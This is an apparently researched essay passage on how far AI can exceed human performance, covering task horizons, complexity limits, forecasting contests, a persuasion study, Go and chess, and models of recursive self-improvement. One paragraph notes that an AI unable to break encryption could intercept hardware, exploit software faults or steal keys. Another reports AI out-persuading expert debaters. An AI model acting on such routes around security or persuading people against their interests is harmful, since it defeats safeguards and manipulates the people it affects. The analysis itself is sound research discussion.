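Newer models also do more for the same money. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A curve of results against compute applies to one generation of methods, and later methods can shift it.

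### What a task horizon leaves out

Estimated time horizons depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

A model's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, rather than random as the formula for independent steps would suggest. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So something besides length makes a task hard for it.

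The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal records from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, where success is harder to define. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives some of OpenAI's figures. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon at no more than a few hours, less than a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks, which is a working week. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them.

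Naam is right about the current level of performance, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The trend in OpenAI's figures is less favourable to him. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and they now complete a larger share of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in well under a year. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which could bias the trend in either direction.

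### Problems that grow exponentially harder

Some people expect a firmer limit from computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A standard example is a driver who must visit several towns and wants the shortest round trip. With 10 towns there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 61 million billion. The best known method that is guaranteed to find the shortest route avoids checking every one, but it still takes about twice as long for each extra town, so a computer a thousand times as fast can add only about ten towns in the same time.

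Most computer scientists believe that every method, whether a mind or a machine uses it, runs into this kind of growth on some maps, though nobody has proved it. Naam used this idea years ago to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. He suggested that designing a better mind could be like simulating molecules, where the work grows much faster than the size of the problem.

Gwern thinks every step of the general argument is weak. The argument is that most important problems are of this hard kind, so even the best mind could solve only slightly larger cases than we can. It would gain only slightly more from them, so the long-run effects would be small.

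The theory is usually about finding a perfect answer in the worst case, but in practice people need neither a perfect answer nor a method that handles the worst case. Researchers have found the shortest route through a map of 85,900 points. By 2007 they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. On a delivery round of 1,000 kilometres, that difference would be less than half a kilometre. These results are strong evidence against the claim that computers can't handle hard problems, but they also mean a superintelligence could hardly improve on the routes we already have.

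Special cases can be much easier than the general problem. A protein of moderate size might have 10^300 possible shapes, and Naam gave protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty. But natural proteins have evolved to fold reliably, and AlphaFold only had to learn how those proteins fold. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

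Complexity theory also leaves out how fast a particular machine runs, and how much speed matters depends on the problem. A machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time if the work doubles with each extra item, but a thousand times as many if the work grows with the square of the number of items. Gwern adds that a cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem eleven times as clever. Such diminishing returns did not stop the growth in brain size that Yudkowsky also cites.

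*10 quick takes about AGI* likewise points out that even when a problem is provably hard in general, a mind may still be able to solve the particular case it faces, or avoid having to solve it. A complexity researcher who writes as lazygraduatestudent agrees only in part, arguing that many problems, including predicting some chaotic systems, are hard in practice as well as in theory, though this doesn't make AI safe. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that complexity is a sounder basis than intelligence for judging what AI can do, because only complexity has exact definitions.

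Computational hardness is most useful as a limit where people have created it on purpose, as in encryption. A common type of encryption key has 128 binary digits, which allows about 3 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and as far as anyone knows, greater intelligence would not provide a practical shortcut. But as Gwern points out, the US National Security Agency has rarely needed to break good encryption. It has intercepted computers in the post and altered them, exploited faults in software, and obtained keys by court order or theft. An AI that couldn't break the encryption could try many of the same methods.

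## How far above human performance the ceilings lie

Records of steady improvement show how fast machines are catching up with people, but not how far they can surpass them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor think machines have little room to surpass people at most work that matters. They argue that computers dominate chess because speed matters so much in it, and that few real tasks are like that. In many other areas they expect a high irreducible error, meaning error that no predictor can remove because the needed information is absent or the process is random. They think "human performance is essentially near that limit".

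*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The paper admits that these predictions need sharpening, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, counts both among the predictions that events have refuted or soon will.

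### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast that a candidate will win scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if she wins and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if she loses. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose 80% is the best estimate anyone could make from the available information. Over many such elections, a forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and no mind can do better. In general, if the best possible estimate is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

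p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on skill. Forecasting 70% when the true probability is 80% adds 0.01 to the expected score, so a forecaster can be noticeably better than a rival at estimating probabilities and score only slightly better.

The ceiling is hard to locate because the formula depends on p, which nobody can observe for an election that happens only once. Better information would also move the ceiling. If local newspapers gave good reason to say 95%, for example, the irreducible error would fall below 0.05.

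### AI against the best forecasters

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professional forecasters at the website Metaculus still clearly beat a team of the best AI systems in the spring of 2025. The following February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

The main running comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute maintains. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts, according to Epoch AI. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better. In April 2026 the best AI scored about 0.059 on the market questions and superforecasters about 0.039, according to Good Judgment's *What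 ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Those scores are equivalent to an error of about 24 percentage points on every question for the AI and about 20 for the superforecasters.

By July the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the measured one about 41% of the time.

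Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, and a statistical adjustment must correct for any difference in difficulty. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. The human score is also less certain than it looks because, as *The copier line* (2026) notes, it gives the superforecasters' 57 market questions the same total weight as their 521 database questions. The institute concedes that its adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

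In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, people and machines answer the same fifty or so questions at the same time. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the summer contest on 5 September and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

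The contest attracted hundreds of entrants, but not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and it covered only four months. It gave the most points to those who stayed closest to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can check the news day and night. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compares such results to exhibition matches. According to the researchers whom the blogger Scott Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI also still seems weaker than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

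### What a narrow lead shows

So far, the best AI forecasters have matched the best people or narrowly beaten them. We should expect a narrow lead if people are already close to the ceiling, because a better forecaster can remove only the small part of the error that comes from poor judgement. But we would also see a narrow lead if the ceiling were much higher and AI had only just overtaken us.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander considers AI forecasting a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, there may be something special about the human level in other skills too. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

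In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives 70% odds that AI will become much better at forecasting than people. The main evidence against this is a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, which makes results hard to predict. The best forecasts in that study scored 0.04 Brier points better than always answering 50%, while Metaculus's professional forecasters, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, score 0.13 points better.

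Alexander then guesses where the ceiling might be, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and perfect foresight 100. If AI improves on people by as much as earlier advances in forecasting improved on what came before, it will level off at 56 or 65. If the gap is like the one in chess, it will reach about 85. If good forecasters have pushed a market to 50% on something that will in fact happen, an AI at one of these ceilings would give it a probability between 54% and 62% on average. These are rough guesses, as he says, but even a high ceiling would leave most of the uncertainty in place. AI has been gaining about 0.9 points a month, so it would need about two years to climb from 35 to 56, the lowest ceiling.

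There is better evidence that ordinary forecasters are far from the ceiling. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. If researchers had tested only regular forecasters, they might have mistaken their errors for irreducible ones. They could be making the same mistake about superforecasters.

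The prediction about geopolitical forecasting has therefore survived, since no AI has been shown to have a meaningful lead over teams of trained people. The reasoning behind it looks weaker, because speed turns out to matter. The forecaster at Preseen writes that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. To answer one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that even if AI levels off soon at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor would deserve less credit than Alexander offers. That seems right, because randomness in world events is little evidence of where the ceiling lies in engineering.

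### Persuasion

The second prediction concerns persuasion, which people have practiced for thousands of years. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this prediction in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a stance on British policy, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

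The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table shows each group's effect relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
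| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did before coaching. No individual in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI. The best debater reached 9.9 points.

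The debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but they improved by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

The gap did close when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, and it then performed exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under the limits, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the effect very well. Accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones.

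The reader's time and patience may soon limit this kind of persuasion. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about four points, but the AI's side of a typical conversation already ran to about 1,900 words, which takes seven or eight minutes to read. Another tripling would take more than twenty minutes to read. A more intelligent persuader could make better use of the reader's time and patience but couldn't increase them.

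The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again months later. The AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

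These results are strong evidence against the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion in text, at least in the short run. But they hardly test the prediction that Narayanan and Kapoor made. Participants lost nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and they earned £1 in about five minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often give to charity willingly. In a real test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something they would regret, such as handing over their savings, and no ethics board would approve that. Evidence is more likely to come from fraud cases, where investigators could compare how much victims lose to human and AI swindlers.

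They could also reply that the AI won because the human got tired, which is one of the weaknesses they were unsure how much to allow for. That would preserve the prediction but make it less interesting, because the human would still have lost the argument.

### Mathematics

The correctness of a proof does not depend on chance, so mathematics has no irreducible error of the kind that limits forecasts. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel did prove that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But this limit applies to every mind, and there is no sign that people are close to proving everything that can be proved.

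In principle, a computer could list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. It would eventually find a proof of every provable theorem, though finding even a short one could take longer than the age of the universe. A better mathematician finds proofs with less searching, and no one knows of a point at which this skill stops being useful. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 using ideas that Fermat's contemporaries did not have.

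AI has begun to exceed some of the best human results. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. The forecaster at Telling the Future writes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, which helped persuade him that they could compete at forecasting.

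When people already know the answers to a test, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could prove something beyond all of us. One such test is FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In 2025 Epoch AI gave 23 of them to eight teams of mathematicians and other strong solvers, who had four and a half hours. The average team solved about 19%, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%. Together the teams solved about 35%, because each knew different subjects. The result shows how much a broad memory helps under time pressure. Newer models do far better than o4-mini did.

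### Go and chess

In Go, perfect play is the ceiling, and handicaps roughly measure the distance to it. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game shows the difference in strength. Before computers mastered the game, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. Fujisawa Hideyuki, a leading player of the 1970s, said that if there were a hundred things to know about Go, he knew seven.

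In January 2018 the Chinese company Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and beat him. So the ceiling is at least about two stones above the best human play, and the old guess of three or four may prove quite good. Whether that is a lot depends on the measure. In stones the gap is familiar, since a professional might give two or three to a very strong amateur, but in even games the best human now has practically no chance. Fujisawa's 7% could also be right, if most of what he didn't know would have improved his play only a little.

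When computers first beat the world chess champion in 1997, a one-pawn head start was enough to give people the advantage again. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns. People could not see most of that room for improvement while the strongest players were human. Games are a favourable case for machines, however, because practice is so easy to get.

### Differences among people

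If extra ability stopped mattering somewhere within the human range, we would have a reason to expect little from minds above that range. In the 1960s some psychologists suggested that intelligence matters for creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. Malcolm Gladwell popularised a similar claim about success in *Outliers* (2008).

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, is the best-known evidence against a threshold. It tested children of about 12 or 13 with the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test. This was hard enough to separate the top 1% of pupils from one another, who all get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests.

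In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 of these children more than 25 years later. All had been in the top 1%. Even among those who earned the same level of degree, the ones with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. In an earlier report, 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

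Tenure rates, however, don't suggest a huge advantage for the very highest scorers. Among 1,650 participants from the top 1%, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university by about the age of 50. In a separate study of 259 people from the top 1 in 10,000, 4.3% had it by the age of 40. The second group had about ten fewer years to earn tenure, and many of its members may have preferred other careers.

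So ability keeps mattering for at least some achievements, with no clear point at which it stops. We can't tell from the studies how much of the difference ability itself caused, because a high score at 12 may also bring encouragement, special courses and a place at a better university.

Extending the pattern beyond people is even harder. IQ measures how rare a person's performance is, not how much intelligence they have. A score of 160 means roughly one person in 30,000 does as well, so a score of 300 would have no meaning among eight billion people. And as with the chimpanzees, differences within one species are little guide to what a different kind of mind could do.

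### What a better mind would improve

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), examines how much room there is above human performance by asking what experts do better than beginners. He accepts that the world limits how well anyone can predict it, but points out that this doesn't show people are near the limit. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from little evidence, which actions best serve a goal.

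On his account, expertise consists mostly of good mental representations. A beginner has to reason through the options, while an expert recognises the kind of situation and knows what to expect. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about.

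A better mind could recognise patterns from far more fires than anyone can attend, including rare combinations of signs. It could also simulate better, finding and testing more explanations for a quiet, hot room before the floor gave way. Sotala concludes that AI could substantially improve on people at both pattern recognition and simulation.

Practice builds such representations only when feedback shows the learner what went wrong. Sotala cites a 1992 survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Those who perform badly face changing problems and often never learn whether they were right, so their poor results could come from a lack of feedback rather than from irreducible error. Forecasting tournaments support this explanation. They score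 people on the kinds of questions that intelligence analysts face, and some participants became superforecasters.

AI can get feedback that no person can. Hindustan Times describes how developers give a forecasting system only information from before a past event, score its answer, change its instructions and repeat the test as often as they like. A person who already knows who won an election can't practise predicting it. But replaying the past helps only if it resembles the future, and developers have to make sure the answer hasn't leaked into the model's training data.

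More feedback isn't always enough, as the coached debaters found. They could see what worked and still couldn't type fast enough to do it.

The table compares the headroom in each field. The row on weather refers to the forecast limit of roughly two weeks.

| Field | Headroom above the best people | What sets the ceiling | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | At least two stones | Perfect play | Strong |
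| Chess | At least 2.4 pawns | Perfect play | Strong |
| Mathematics | Probably very large | What the axioms can prove, and the time to find it | Strong that there is room, weak on how much |
| Changing opinions by text | About 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale so far | Probably readers' time and attention | Strong for immediate effects, weaker for lasting ones |
| Persuading people against their own interest | Unknown | Probably people's caution and outside safeguards | Very weak |
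| Forecasting world events months ahead | Small so far | Chance and missing information | Moderate for parity with people, weak for the ceiling |
| Weather on a given day months ahead | Practically none | Growth of small errors | Strong |

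## Whether AI can improve itself faster than the work gets harder

How quickly AI could improve beyond human performance depends partly on who does the research. If AI systems take over AI research, each better system speeds up the search for the next one. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so the pace could rise, hold steady or fall.

### Proportionality and recalcitrance

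Good's intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117.

Chalmers expected a 10% increase in intelligence to produce an even larger increase in the next generation. As evidence, in a passage quoted in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he compares Turing with an average person. Chalmers thinks the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

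In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the same question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose a system does all its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the increases in optimization power and recalcitrance cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

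Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could simplify the copy to make it run faster, and a system trained on a small collection of texts could then read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. Bostrom concedes that work on brain emulations may soon meet diminishing returns.

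### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that its intelligence will then grow ever faster until it is hundreds or thousands of times ours. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks an extraordinary claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, and that a trend isn't enough. In 1960 a famous model implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

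Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad cites two more examples from other studies. Drug companies got over forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He says AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easiest ideas run out no matter who does the research.

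A single slow step can limit the speed of the whole process. If engineers eliminated nine-tenths of a program's running time but couldn't reduce the rest, the program would run only ten times as fast. Physics and money also limit progress. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Besides the study by Thompson and colleagues, he cites the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

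He thinks the Turing example fails for several reasons. It is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also depends on equating intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still could not have designed a computer. It is unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves. Turing's achievements may also show that his design ability was far above average rather than slightly above it.

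These criticisms of Chalmers are convincing, because one early success can't show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations of machines. But Thorstad's evidence doesn't show that self-improvement would stall, because the research in his examples didn't produce anything that went on to do research itself.

### Felten's logarithm

The computer scientist Ed Felten described a case in which self-improvement barely speeds up at all, in a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. He starts from the straight-line rise of chess ratings. If designing machines is like chess, a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence:

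dI/dt = c log I

Over a long time T, intelligence then grows roughly like T log T, which is only somewhat faster than a straight line. The logarithm of a million is twice the logarithm of a thousand, so a machine with a million units of intelligence gains only twice as many units a year as a machine with a thousand. Between year 100 and year 1,000, T log T grows about fifteen-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line.

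Felten finds it very plausible that machine design is like chess, but says nobody can know. The analogy relies on Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so the straight line in chess partly reflects the choice of scale. His equation also leaves out that a company that makes its AI researchers twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same computers. Under the equation, going from a thousand units of research labour to a million would only double the rate of progress, and Felten gives no evidence that returns diminish so sharply.

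### Why diminishing returns do not settle the matter

A simple model quantifies the competition between better researchers and harder problems. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do. The returns parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research effort available per month.

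Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the research now goes twice as fast, the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

| r | Research per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 27 years |
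| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |

Returns diminish in every row, since each doubling takes more research than the last. But at an r of 1.2, the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty, so progress accelerates. Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 9.2 times as long as the first. At an r of 0.7, progress slows because each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

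By Bloom's figure, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, at one doubling every two years, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the research on the next, chips would have improved faster and faster. The difficulty of improving AI software may rise much faster than it did for chips, but falling research productivity alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

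The model assumes that r stays constant, that AI can do every part of the research, that twice as many copies do twice as much work, and that the research doesn't need more chips. It also sets no minimum time for an improvement. Nobody expects all of these assumptions to hold forever. At an r of 1.2, the software would be a trillion times as efficient after forty doublings, and the next doubling would take less than two days. A finite number of chips can't do an infinite amount of work, so growth has to slow before its rate becomes infinite. But even if growth stopped after ten doublings, the software would be about a thousand times as efficient as when it started.

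### The length of the loop

The philosopher Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models like this one make infinite growth look too easy. They treat improvement as continuous, but in practice a new system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time between systems the generation time and proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

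In an example Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. If each generation took at least a month, there could be at most 48 in those four years. Each could be a huge improvement, and growth could be faster than any exponential, but the speed would stay finite.

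Training runs for the most advanced models can now take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how far that can go. Ord expects the time between generations to reach some minimum, which would end the most explosive phase. He also notes that a model of software efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. AI could do research on intelligence as well, so he thinks such a model of efficiency may understate what would happen.

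### Two versions of the hypothesis

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, reply to critics such as Thorstad. They distinguish two versions of the singularity hypothesis. The strong version keeps the ambitious growth assumptions, while the weak version claims only that there will be a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence on recent progress in machine learning.

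The distinction is useful because several of Thorstad's objections are about how long growth can last. If a bottleneck stopped progress after ten doublings in three years, the strong version would be false, but AI companies and governments would still have had very little time to prepare. But the weak version doesn't imply machines as far above us as we are above mice.

### Estimates of r

In work for Epoch AI in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

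That forecast depends heavily on where r falls in the range. In the simple model, for the pace to rise tenfold, the software has to become about 130 times as efficient if r is 1.9, but a million times as efficient if r is 1.2. The estimates of r come from a few years in which efficiency improved by far less than that, so they can't show whether r would stay constant over such a large improvement.

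Davidson and Tom Houlden used an even wider range in 2025, from 0.4 to 3.6 with 1.2 in the middle. They thought a software explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, but was unlikely to fit more than ten.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r at about 1. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, taking efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year. But they list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, r would be about 2.1 with tenfold growth, 0.8 with the 2.5-fold growth estimated for the largest training runs, and 0.4 with the 1.5-fold growth estimated for small ones. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, since some cover only the first stage of training. Still,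 the available data don't show whether r is above or below 1.

### Experiments and identical copies

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips.

Whether this stops an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It still could if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already predict the results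 of large training runs from much smaller ones, and that AI might find better ways to do this.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm is useless until there is enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, automated researchers could discover much better methods but have to wait for more chips to use them.

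Another objection is that twice as many copies may not do twice as much research. A critic of *Rebooting the Singularity* argued that identical copies lack the different ideas and training that each new researcher brings. One of its authors replied that copies of an excellent engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people must eventually accept weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies might increase output proportionally, but said that a company staffed entirely by copies would have all the original engineer's blind spots, while research benefits from people who disagree.

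In the simple model with an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, so progress accelerates only if doubling the number of copies increases useful research by more than 78%. Estimates of r from past data already include some duplicated work by human researchers. Identical copies would therefore prevent acceleration only if they wasted enough additional effort to keep the increase at or below 78%.

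### A threshold that is not a level of intelligence

The model has a threshold at an r of 1, but crossing it doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes this kind of threshold with a number similar to the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for infections. It is the boost that an improvement in AI could give to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and other delays, then divided by how much harder the improvement makes the next one to find.

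Suppose a better model could make research 6% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because people can't review the model's work fast enough. If the remaining problems are 2% harder, the ratio of the remaining 3% gain to the added difficulty is 1.5, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If the problems are 4% harder, the ratio is 0.75 and the gains shrink with each cycle. Even at a ratio of 1.5, a small gain can grow by at most half in each cycle, no matter how much money a company spends.

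Fast progress doesn't prove that AI has crossed the threshold, because companies can also speed up research by hiring more people and buying more chips. AI could also cross it without any visible change at first. Two competing companies could cross it together even if neither would alone. If each has a number of 0.6 by itself and gets a boost of 0.5 from the other's discoveries, the number for the pair is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Burtsev expects problems to get harder within any one approach to AI, which would eventually bring the number back below 1 unless someone found a new approach.

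### Whether better AI research makes AI better at everything

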